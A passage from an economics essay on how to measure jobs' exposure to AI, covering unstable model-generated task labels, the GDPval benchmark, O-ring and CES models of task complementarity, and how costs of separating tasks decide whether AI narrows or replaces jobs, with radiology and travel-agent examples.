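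A language model's ratings of the same tasks can also change with its settings. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked language models to rate O*NET tasks without any evidence. When the researchers changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, more than 20% of the labels changed. When they supplied news reports, research abstracts and workplace facts, fewer than 1.6% did. Unstable labels are a weak basis for a retraining budget, though stable labels can also be wrong, since a model could make the same mistake every time.

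*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), by the same researchers, measures the effect of the half score for missing software. It compares GPT-4's labels from 2023 with new labels from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave these models evidence about current AI systems. The table shows how many American workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 50%, depending on how much credit a task gets if AI would need more software or the ability to handle images to do it.

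| Credit | 2023 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| ¼ | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| ½ | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| ¾ | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 labels, the number of exposed workers grows more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom, although every task keeps the same label. The number varies less with the 2026 labels because the new models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes that depend on this credit, compared with 41% in 2023. The choice of row also affects whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen between the two sets of labels.

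Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because the choice depends on what the index is for. This is right for any single date, but over time developers build the software or fail to, and tasks move from one class to another. The 2026 instructions already assume an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs, which the 2023 instructions did not.

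Rankings of occupations are more reliable than counts of workers. Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted a version of their index to match how people use Anthropic's Claude. Its ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ranking when the credit was ½ or more, but only 0.54 with no credit. Some occupations' scores still changed a lot at a credit of ½, with general pediatricians falling from 0.48 to 0.05 and paralegals rising from 0.53 to 0.86. A claim that office work is more exposed than manual work is therefore much safer than a claim that 36 million workers are exposed.

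### Comparing AI's work with an expert's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests what AI produces instead of relying on opinions about what it could do. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and 44 occupations within them that account for a large share of their sector's wages and consist mostly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own real work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slides. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

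The main scores come from 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation. Other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabeled work products, including one made by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models had a recognizable style, and the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included its name. Experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, so the scores partly reflect the experts' taste.

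Of the seven models tested at the launch in 2025, the best was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have overtaken all seven, so this score is useful mainly as a baseline.

A score of 47.6% means that the model is roughly as good as the expert, since two equally good experts would each win or tie at least half the time. It doesn't mean that the model could do 47.6% of professional work. A model could also lose a comparison even though an employer would happily use its work. GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, and prompting it to check its files raised its win rate by five percentage points. These narrow losses count the same in the score as a disastrous error, which could cost far more than the model saved.

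Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge what they left out. Each request includes the full context for the task, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. The model has one attempt and cannot ask questions. They excluded tasks that require communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or personal data. In a separate experiment, a model performed worse when given less context.

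GDPval also makes a good case for testing capability anyway. Figures on adoption and economic growth arrive late, and earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy. A test like this can show that a system produces professional-quality work before many employers have tried it.

### From a share to a whole job

Suppose a future system matches experts on 80% of the tasks in a test like this. We could conclude that it does 80% of the job only if four assumptions hold.

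The first assumption is that the test samples the job's tasks fairly. GDPval covers tasks that start with a complete request and end with a file, and much of the work it omits is probably harder for AI. But GDPval could also understate what AI can do in a job, because seven-hour projects may be harder than the short requests that fill many people's days. Studies test this assumption when they evaluate AI's output as part of real work, with the original gaps left in the instructions.

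The weights also have to be right. GDPval's main score counts each of the 220 tasks equally, so an occupation with millions of workers counts no more than a small one. Better records of how people spend their time would help, but even accurate weights describe the job as it was before AI. If the data scientist no longer has to draft reports, she may spend more time presenting them. Evidence on how firms reorganize work shows how quickly the weights go out of date.

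The linear sum makes a third assumption, shared with the economists' usual model, that tasks are technologically independent. It has no term for the damage that an error in cleaning the data can do to later tasks. Economists have studied this problem in production processes where one faulty part can ruin the product.

Finally, joining the tasks has to take no extra work. Suppose AI fully takes over the first four tasks in the example: cleaning the data, building the pipeline, drafting the report and making the charts. These take the data scientist 10 hours of a 40-hour week. But she still has to explain the business question, supply the data, and study the results well enough to present them. If this takes six extra hours, she saves four hours, or 10% of her week instead of 25%.

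Gupta and Kumar point out that earlier exposure indices implicitly treat every task as something AI can complete without a person's help. Their own index multiplies each task's score by an estimate of how far AI can complete it without handing work back to a person. This estimate is rough because it relies on their deductions for certain words, and "consult with clients", for example, triggers none. Research on how firms divide work between people and AI gives more direct evidence about hand-off costs. These costs could also fall sharply if one system did all four tasks in a row, as Gupta and Kumar expect.

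## What changes when the quality of one task affects the value of the rest?

A weighted sum of task scores is accurate only if failing at one task doesn't lower the value of the others, and in many jobs it does. A data scientist who misunderstands which customers a dataset covers can build a flawless pipeline and present the findings well, and the company will still make the wrong decision. Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

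### Averages and products

Kremer's model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them:

$$Y=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_n$$

Here *Y* is output and each *q* is a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the chance of doing that task well enough for the product to work.

An AI system that does nine of a job's ten tasks at 99% quality and the tenth at 20% has an average quality of 91%, but the product of its task qualities is 0.99⁹ × 0.2, or about 18%. A system that does all ten tasks at 91% has the same average and a product of 39%, so it is about twice as useful.

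Multiplying also changes which improvements are worth making. Making the first system perfect at its nine strong tasks would raise its output from 18% to 20%, while raising its weak task from 20% to 40% would double the system's output. Small differences also compound across tasks. Someone who does each of ten tasks right 99% of the time gets the whole job right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who averages 95% on each.

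Kremer's model also explains why firms might group people of similar skill. If two workers do their task at 90% quality and two at 50%, pairing like with like produces 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of output, while mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), which extends the model to workers with two tasks each, attributes this sorting to the multiplication, because a better colleague adds more to the output of someone who is already good. Unreliable software should likewise reduce an excellent team's output more than a poor team's, because more of the excellent team's work would otherwise have succeeded.

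### What workers do with the time they save

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to a single worker who divides a fixed number of hours among all the tasks in a job. The economist Alex Imas sets out the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The quality of a task equals the worker's productivity, *a*, times the hours spent on it, so quality can now exceed 1. The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ for a fixed cost, and the worker then spreads the same *h* hours over fewer tasks. With *k* of *n* tasks automated, output is

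$$Y(k)=\theta^{k}\left(\frac{a\,h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not results from the paper. A worker has ten hours for five tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Each machine does its task at a quality of 1, half what the worker achieves by spending two hours on each task.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Quality the latest machine needs to raise output |
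|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2⁵ = 32 | |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5⁴ = 39.1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.33³ = 37.0 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 5 | 5² = 25 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | | 1 | 10 |

The first machine is much worse than the worker at its task, yet output rises from 32 to 39 because the worker can spend an extra half hour on each of the other four tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. A second identical machine would lower output, even though the tasks are identical, because it would replace work that the worker now does better than before. A linear exposure index would give all five tasks the same score.

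The example assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, which is generous. If doubling the hours spent on a task made the result only 1.4 times as good, the first machine would need to reach 64% of the worker's original quality to raise output, instead of 41%. If extra time made no difference, the machine would have to be as good as the worker. A data scientist might use an extra day to understand the business question much better, but she would gain little from spending it on a chart that was already clear.

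Some field evidence supports the focus mechanism. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, Gong and Png (2023) studied cashiers at four outlets of a Singapore supermarket group. The cashiers rotated between ordinary counters, where they scanned goods and took payment, and counters where a machine took the payment. They scanned more than 10% faster at the counters with machines, and the slower cashiers improved more. At ordinary counters, scanning 1% faster was associated with taking about 0.66% longer to collect payment, which suggests that the two tasks competed for the same effort. The experiment measured speed, not quality, and Gong and Png could not separate the effect of the machine from that of specializing in one task.

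Evidence from help-wanted ads is also consistent with the idea that automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, found that employers asked for more detailed skills after they automated part of their work. However, ads show what employers want, not how well anyone does the job.

### Why firms might automate several tasks at once

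Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if machines improve smoothly. To see why, suppose in the same illustration that each machine has a quality of 2 and costs the equivalent of 55 units of output.

| Machines | Output | Cost of machines | Output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 78 | 55 | 23 |
| 2 | 148 | 110 | 38 |
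| 3 | 200 | 165 | 35 |

Renting one machine is unprofitable, but renting two is profitable because the second multiplies output that the first has already raised. If machine quality rose slightly, from 1.95 to 2.03, the firm would go from renting none to renting three. Someone watching only adoption might conclude that the machines had suddenly become much better. Demirer and colleagues also predict sudden adoption, but in their model it depends on which tasks are next to each other in the workflow.

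Dependence between tasks is a problem for any method that scores tasks separately and then predicts which ones firms will automate. For example, whether a firm automates report drafting may depend on whether it has already automated the analysis. A task's chance of being automated can therefore change a great deal while its score stays the same.

### Can automation raise a worker's pay?

Gans and Goldfarb show that labor income can rise under partial automation, because good machines raise the value of the tasks that still limit output. They conclude that linear exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements, that is, when doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor similarly argued that cheaper or more reliable machines at some steps increase the value of the "remaining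 human links in the production chain".

Higher productivity per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs, though. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can then make ten, and customers still want only ten a day, the firm needs one worker. If a lower price attracts enough new customers, the firm may hire more workers.

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a hopeful view, suggesting that once AI has taken over 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the remaining tenth. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers might then do more valuable work, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on how the remaining tasks fit together and how much more legal work clients would buy, and exposure scores include neither.

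### Between an average and a strict bottleneck

Few jobs behave exactly like either an average or Kremer's product. Economists describe the range with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures the percentage change in the relative use of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and charts become 1% cheaper compared with interviews, a firm will use about 0.5% more charts per interview. A high elasticity means that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

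The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function builds this into a formula. Applied to task quality, with weights *w* that add up to 1, it is

$$Q=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,q_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*Q* is the quality level that would give the same result if every task were done at it. The table applies the formula to the AI system with nine tasks at 99% and one at 20%, weighting all tasks equally.

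| Elasticity σ | How the tasks combine | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes: an ordinary average | 91% |
| 1 | Multiplication | 84% |
| 0.5 | Weak links | 71% |
| 0.3 | Stronger weak links | 49% |
| 0 | Strict bottleneck: the worst task sets the level | 20% |

Kremer's model belongs in the row for an elasticity of 1. Kremer multiplies all ten qualities together and gets 18%, while *Q* expresses the same result as the quality of one typical task, 84%. Ten tasks at 84% each also multiply to 18%.

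When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that output can't exceed the amount of the one scarce task, even with infinite amounts of every other task. They use an elasticity of 0.3 for the American economy. Most studies of how easily firms can substitute capital for labor find values below 1. Jones and Tonetti treat these values as an upper limit on the elasticity because the studies also capture firms moving tasks from workers to machines.

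Since 2000, computing power has grown enormously, but the share of income that American businesses spend on computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper.

Using this elasticity, Jones and Tonetti calculate that about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 while their existing machines kept improving. The calculation depends on a history of which tasks machines took over and when. They got this history from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call it a "heroic measurement".

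All of this evidence concerns industries and the whole economy. The elasticity between cleaning data and presenting findings could be quite different, and a company choosing software for its data scientists would need to know it. Still, the economy-wide estimates give a reason to doubt the assumption, implicit in a linear score, that tasks are perfect substitutes.

### How much can speeding up part of a job save?

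Time sets a limit even when AI does its tasks perfectly. Suppose AI speeds up tasks that fill 30% of the data scientist's 40-hour week, and makes them ten times faster. Those 12 hours shrink to 1.2, and the other 28 stay the same. She can now do the same work in 29.2 hours, so she gets through 40/29.2, or about 1.37, times as much in a full week. In general, if a share *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

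$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If AI instantly did the tasks that take up 30% of a worker's time, Amdahl's law from computer science implies that the whole job would speed up only 1.43 times. A better model could therefore be much faster on a test of those tasks and make almost no difference to how long the job takes.

The limit assumes that each finished project needs the same mix of tasks as before, and that the data scientist can use the time she saves on the rest of the work. If she spends it waiting for a manager to answer a question, she may finish no more projects than before. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, bottlenecks likewise hold back growth less when workers can move quickly from automated tasks to the ones that remain.

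Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, presents a related formula from Jones and Tonetti's work. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of costs, and the inputs to other tasks do not change, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive AI for making software would raise output by only about 2%. If software's share were 30%, output would rise to 1.43 times its original level, the same as the limit for the data scientist. With that 30% share and an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise to only 1.17 times its original level.

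The choice of elasticity, which is uncertain, can also halve a forecast. In January 2026, Anthropic used records of how people used its Claude models to estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth over the next decade. Allowing for Claude's failures reduced this to about 1 point. Treating tasks as complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, reduced the original 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9, according to The Scaffold's newsletter *The work that remains*. Because this lower figure follows from the elasticity Anthropic chose, it does not confirm the O-ring framework, although the newsletter calls it the first large-scale empirical confirmation.

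### Jobs with the same score can have different futures

Two occupations can have the same average exposure but depend on their unexposed tasks in very different ways. Imas compares a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. The consultant analyzes data, makes slides, talks to clients and coordinates a team. AI might do much of the analysis and the slides, which would leave more time for clients. The truck driver has one main task, and a machine that can do it reliably could replace the driver. The driver may therefore be at greater risk of losing the job, even though the consultant's average exposure to AI is higher.

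A summary based on the lowest task score should count only the tasks the job can't do without. A barber who keeps poor accounts, for example, can still give an excellent haircut. O*NET's importance ratings help only a little in identifying essential tasks, because a task can be important without being essential.

A list of a job's tasks may leave out an essential one. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he knew of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He suggested that the view of jobs as bundles of tasks might be incomplete. Demand, regulation and slow adoption could also explain the growth, so radiology doesn't prove him right. But his point applies to O-ring models as much as to linear ones, because both start from a list of tasks and can't reveal a bottleneck that the list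 omits.

An AI system's best score may matter more than its worst to someone who wants to cause harm. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to economic output but still help an attacker hack the financial system.

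### When a weak task matters less

Kremer's model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together, which overstates how much one bad task hurts a lot of office work. A report with an ugly chart is still worth reading, and people can often drop a task, try it again or catch the mistake before it does damage.

Retrying can greatly help the system with one weak task if its attempts at that task are independent and somebody can always recognize a success. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time, and the chance of getting the whole job right would rise from 18% to 82%. The gain is smaller for a model that fails at some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

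Feedback from a person may help more than retrying without it. Anthropic estimated that when software sent Claude a single request, it succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In conversations, where users could correct it along the way, it succeeded half the time on tasks of about 19 hours. The comparison is rough, because the 19 hours is an extrapolation, Claude estimated the task lengths, and users choose tasks they expect to go well. Still, it suggests that a score from a single attempt can understate what a person and an AI system achieve together.

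An employer can also give the weak task to a person. If that person gets it right 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 90% of the time, and AI still does nine of the ten tasks. One weak task is therefore strong evidence that AI can't do the job autonomously, but much weaker evidence that it isn't useful.

People make errors too, and theirs also compound across tasks. A person who gets each of ten tasks right 95% of the time gets the whole job right 60% of the time. An AI system that gets nine of them right 99% of the time would match that person even if it got the tenth right only 66% of the time. Critics of task scores sometimes compound the AI's errors but compare the result with a person who makes none, which is no fairer than averaging the task scores and ignoring how errors compound.

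### When machines can do the last task

Bottlenecks protect workers, but they can also attract the investment that removes them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve at a task as data about it accumulate. Tasks with little data hold back production, so firms direct more capital to them, which helps machines catch up. Under the model's main assumption, the economy approaches full automation even if tasks are complements. The result does not establish how long this takes, and therefore how long workers would be protected.

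In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), disputes how much weak links will hold growth back and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones presented in a talk. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, sees this disagreement as the main reason the two camps' forecasts are so far apart.

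Autor's slides describe how pay changes once machines can do every task. Until then, the value of an extra hour of human work grows as fast as the economy. Afterward, an hour of work is worth only the computing power it saves. People still have plenty to do, but their work no longer matters much.

In the illustration with five tasks, the fifth machine needs a quality of 10 to raise output, but a firm may automate the task before then and accept lower output because it no longer has to pay the worker. Imas argues that this gives firms a much stronger reason to spend, say, $10 million on automating the only task left in a job than on automating one of twenty. A commenter on Imas's essay inferred that white-collar workers could become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. Average task scores could rise steadily throughout without showing when the effect on pay reverses.

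## Why are tasks bundled into jobs, and when can AI split them apart?

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a firm can give any one task to a machine and leave the rest with the worker. In practice, separating a task takes work, like the extra hours the data scientist spent briefing AI and studying its results. If this work costs more than the machine saves, the firm will leave the task with the worker, however well the machine does it. Economists studied this problem long before AI because it also affects how firms divide work among people.

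### When specialization stops paying

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market was the main limit on specialization. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a paper first published in 1992, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually matters more. In their model, a team of *n* equally able workers divides up all the tasks needed to make a product. In a larger team, each person does fewer tasks and gets better at them, so output per worker, *B*, rises. But misunderstandings, shirking and disputes also increase, so the coordination cost per worker, *C*, rises too. The best team size is where one more specialist adds as much cost as benefit:

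$$B'(n)=C'(n)$$

As a made-up example, suppose each worker in a team of *n* people produces 100 times the square root of *n* units of output, minus 20 units for each colleague they must coordinate with. Output per worker is highest with six people, each doing a sixth of the tasks. If the coordination loss fell to 10 units per colleague, the best team size would be 25, and each job would contain about a quarter as many tasks. A technology that makes coordination easier could therefore narrow jobs without doing any of the tasks in them.

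Becker and Murphy give the example of pediatricians, most of whom do not specialize in one childhood disease. A specialist would know more about that disease, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Specialists do exist for liver disease and cancer, where the extra knowledge is worth the inconvenience.

### Why one person does several tasks

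Tasks are often bundled into one job because they need the same background knowledge. A historian who specialized in a

 span of only a few years would constantly have to consult the people who studied the years before and after. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a radiologist, who reads a scan better after speaking to the patient and reviewing the clinical record.

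Doing one task can also make a person better at the next. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines a programmer who spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, she may save less than half her time, because she knows her own code better than the AI's. In a 40-hour week, if she debugs the AI's code at 80% of her usual speed, debugging takes 25 hours instead of 20, and she saves 15 hours. If she debugs at half her usual speed, it takes all 40 hours and she saves nothing.

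Tasks are also bundled because people may not know in advance which one comes next. A customer who calls about a simple bug may turn out to have a much harder problem with the account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a Chinese customer-service firm that had used its own specialized AI model for two years. A senior manager told him that giving the routine calls to AI and the delicate ones to people would mean switching between them so often that "the coordination cost would be too high."

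Employers also need to know who is responsible for the result. If a client complains about a report that AI drafted and a person edited, it may be hard to tell whether the mistake came from the draft or the edit. When the work carries legal liability, as an audit does, banks and regulators want a person to sign for all of it.

### What happens when AI can do half a job

In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one of the tasks within the job or do that task by itself while a person does the other. They call a bundle weak if the tasks are cheap to separate and strong if they are not.

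Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst who earns $50 an hour spends four hours on the analysis for each report and four hours advising the client. AI could help her do the analysis in two hours for a fee of $20. Or it could do the analysis alone for $40, but then she would have to brief it and study its results before she could advise the client.

| Arrangement | AI | Analyst's two tasks | Briefing and studying results | Total |
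|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| AI assists her | $20 | $300 | $0 | $320 |
| AI works alone, half an hour to separate | $40 | $200 | $25 | $265 |
| AI works alone, three hours to separate | $40 | $200 | $150 | $390 |

If separating the tasks takes half an hour, the firm will split them and her job will narrow to advising clients. If it takes three hours, the firm will keep the job whole and give her an assistant. The firm's choice changes at 1.6 hours. In the strong bundle, even free AI would not change that choice, because splitting would still cost $350, compared with $300 for assistance. Yet the AI's ability to do the analysis and its score on a test of analysis are the same in both cases.

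The total amount of human work also depends on demand. In the weak bundle, each report takes 4.5 hours of the analyst's time instead of eight. If the firm passes on all its savings, the price falls by about a third, and customers would have to buy 78% more reports to keep analysts as busy as before. That would require each 1% cut in price to raise sales by about 1.4%. Garicano and colleagues likewise find that AI substitutes for workers in weak bundles when demand responds too little to price.

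A strong bundle doesn't guarantee full employment either. With AI assistance, a report takes six hours instead of eight, so analysts would lose work unless sales rose by a third. The bundle more reliably protects their share of the revenue, which is 94% with assistance and 85% after a cheap split. The split may also lower their hourly pay. Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy* that if AI takes over the part of a job that required expertise, more people can do what remains.

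Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of computerization and bookkeeping clerks 98%. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that the number of accountants and auditors will grow by 5% over the decade to 2034, while the number of clerks will fall by 6%. Garicano's explanation is that recording transactions is easy to separate from other work, whereas an accountant interprets tax law for a particular client and is legally responsible for the result. The Bureau's figures are only projections, though, and they don't show that his explanation is right.

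### The autonomy threshold

In their book *Messy Jobs*, Garicano, Li and Wu call the level of ability at which AI can do the work alone the autonomy threshold. Until AI reaches that threshold, it makes workers more productive, as cruise control helps a driver; after that, it replaces them, as a self-driving car does. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of his July talk, the threshold rises as work gets messier, that is, as it bundles more tasks together and depends more on relationships.

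AI can work alone on a self-contained task, such as writing a function to a precise specification, if it can do that one task reliably. The tasks in a messy job are harder to separate, so to work alone there, AI has to manage every task that might come up, or recognize the ones it can't manage and hand them over without losing context. It may also need people to trust it with information they would not write down.

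In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, Garicano describes a junior customer-support agent who becomes increasingly effective with AI help, until the AI is good enough to replace her. He adds that firms and governments also influence the point at which AI replaces a worker. Notaries in continental Europe, for example, owe their position to the law rather than to technological limits.

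Messiness alone does little to protect a job from automation. A receptionist deals with unpredictable visitors all day, but Garicano thinks a kiosk could do the job because the work requires little difficult thinking.

Nobody has expressed the threshold on a scale that can be compared with a test score, and Garicano acknowledges little good research on which bundles will survive. The theory becomes circular if economists call a bundle strong because the job survived, since it would then fit any outcome and couldn't predict which jobs will survive. A proper test would first measure the cost of separating the tasks and then see which jobs AI split.

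### Radiologists and travel agents

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would soon outperform them. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Yet American training programs offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Slashdot's summary of that article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts it at $571,000.

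Garicano sees radiology as a strong bundle. He cites a small 2013 study that found radiologists spent only 36% of their time looking at scans and the rest on other work, such as teaching and talking to patients and other doctors. A reader of Works in Progress pointed out that conversations with colleagues took up only 17.8%, so the job is less sociable than people often infer from the 36% figure.

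The bundle can explain why hospitals still need radiologists, but not why they need more of them. If AI read every scan instantly and nobody had to check its work, radiologists could handle about 1.56 times as many cases in the same hours. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists unless the number of scans grew. That number has probably been growing. Experts interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* pointed to an aging population and more use of imaging in diagnosis.

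AI may also be worse at reading scans than its test results suggest. Slashdot's summary reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital, and that only 48% of radiologists use AI. Regulation could matter too. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that two professional bodies asked the FDA to hold off on creating an approval route for AI that works without a radiologist. Radiology therefore refutes the idea that good test scores quickly eliminate a job, but it is weak evidence for bundling in particular.

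Travel agents had a weaker bundle because searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of their work. Websites took over those tasks. Garicano cites Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics, who found that employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies, however, rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation replaced the weak part of the job and the remaining agents kept the strong part, such as planning complicated trips for wealthy clients.

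A reader of Silicon Continent objected that agents' average pay could have risen just because the lowest-paid agents left. If six of ten agents earn 75% of the private-sector average and four earn 105%, their average is 87%. If the six then lose their jobs and the other four slip to 99%, the average rises to 99%, as in the data, although every agent is worse off. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same agents over time. The fall in employment is much better evidence than the rise in pay, and it fits the prediction for a weak bundle.

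### How firms redraw the boundaries

A firm that splits off one task also has to decide what to do with the others. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models jobs whose pay depends on the most expert task in them. Adding simple tasks to an expert's job wastes expensive time, but anyone else who takes them on has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Firms set the boundaries of jobs by balancing these two costs.

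In this model, automation splits a job if the machine has a standard interface, so that anyone can supply the inputs and use the results. If operating the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the case, automation can widen the job instead. Firms have long used standard interfaces to move work elsewhere. *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry* (2026) describes how a company that outsources a service such as medical coding leaves daily supervision to the supplier and tracks only a few results it can verify.

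Gans also finds that AI can change how tasks are divided into jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the knowledge lost when one worker hands work to another. A system that gave the next worker an accurate account of what the last one did could make it worthwhile to split a job between two people. A task-share score would not capture this change, because the AI would have done none of the job's original tasks.

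It is hard to predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Demirer and colleagues also model job boundaries, as a trade-off between the skill a broad job requires and the coordination a narrow one requires, and they decline to predict which way jobs will change. Gans describes a hospital whose AI has begun to read images. The hospital could combine advising physicians and overseeing the AI in one broad role, or give the two tasks to different specialists, and each choice rewards different skills. An earlier version of Gans's paper shows that a study that assumes the old job boundaries can mistake a wage gain from AI for a loss, or a loss for a gain.

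Direct evidence is still scarce. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares job postings that involve AI with other postings. The AI-related postings included slightly more tasks on average, and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. This suggests some rebundling, at least where AI is part of the project. But clients who want AI work may always have wanted unusual combinations, and freelance projects are a poor guide to permanent jobs because the client has already separated the work from the company's other work.

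### Benchmark designers separate the task first

Somebody also has to separate a task from a job before an AI system can attempt it in a test. GDPval's complete requests and METR's clear instructions result from that work. In the analyst's case, such a test would compare the AI's analysis with hers but omit the time it takes to separate the analysis from the advice. That time, either half an hour or three hours, determined whether her job narrowed.

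Suppose a manager tells a data scientist that customers seem unhappy and asks her to look into it. A benchmark version of this task might give the AI a file of support tickets and ask it to chart the most common complaints in each month since March. Whoever wrote that version has already decided that the tickets are the right evidence, that complaints are the right thing to count, and that the trouble began in March. These decisions may have been the hardest part of the work, and the AI isn't scored on them.

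The omission matters less in jobs that already resemble the benchmark, such as contract programming, where the programmer often receives a written specification and returns testable code. An article in the *Financial Times*, quoted in That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2026-04-17* (2026), classes contract programmers and many junior ones as weak bundles for this reason. A high score is a fairly direct warning for them, but it means less for a senior engineer who spends much of the week finding out what to build.

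Preparing a benchmark task can also cost more than separating the same task at work. Test designers have to check that the instructions are fair and the scoring is consistent, which an employer may not need to do. An employer can also design a standard request form once and use it thousands of times, which lowers the cost per task. And AI at work may be able to ask questions or read last year's report, which many tests don't allow. So the time designers spend preparing a test is a poor estimate of what it would cost a firm to separate the task.

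Asking practitioners to write the tasks, as OpenAI did, helps make them realistic, but it still selects for separable work, because people can only write up the parts of their work that they can separate from the rest. In the comment that Willison reproduces, Narayanan asks whether readers could break their own job into well-defined tasks so that automating every task would automate the job. He suspects that most readers would say no, but would find the idea plausible for jobs they know less well.

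### Will bundles stay hard to split?

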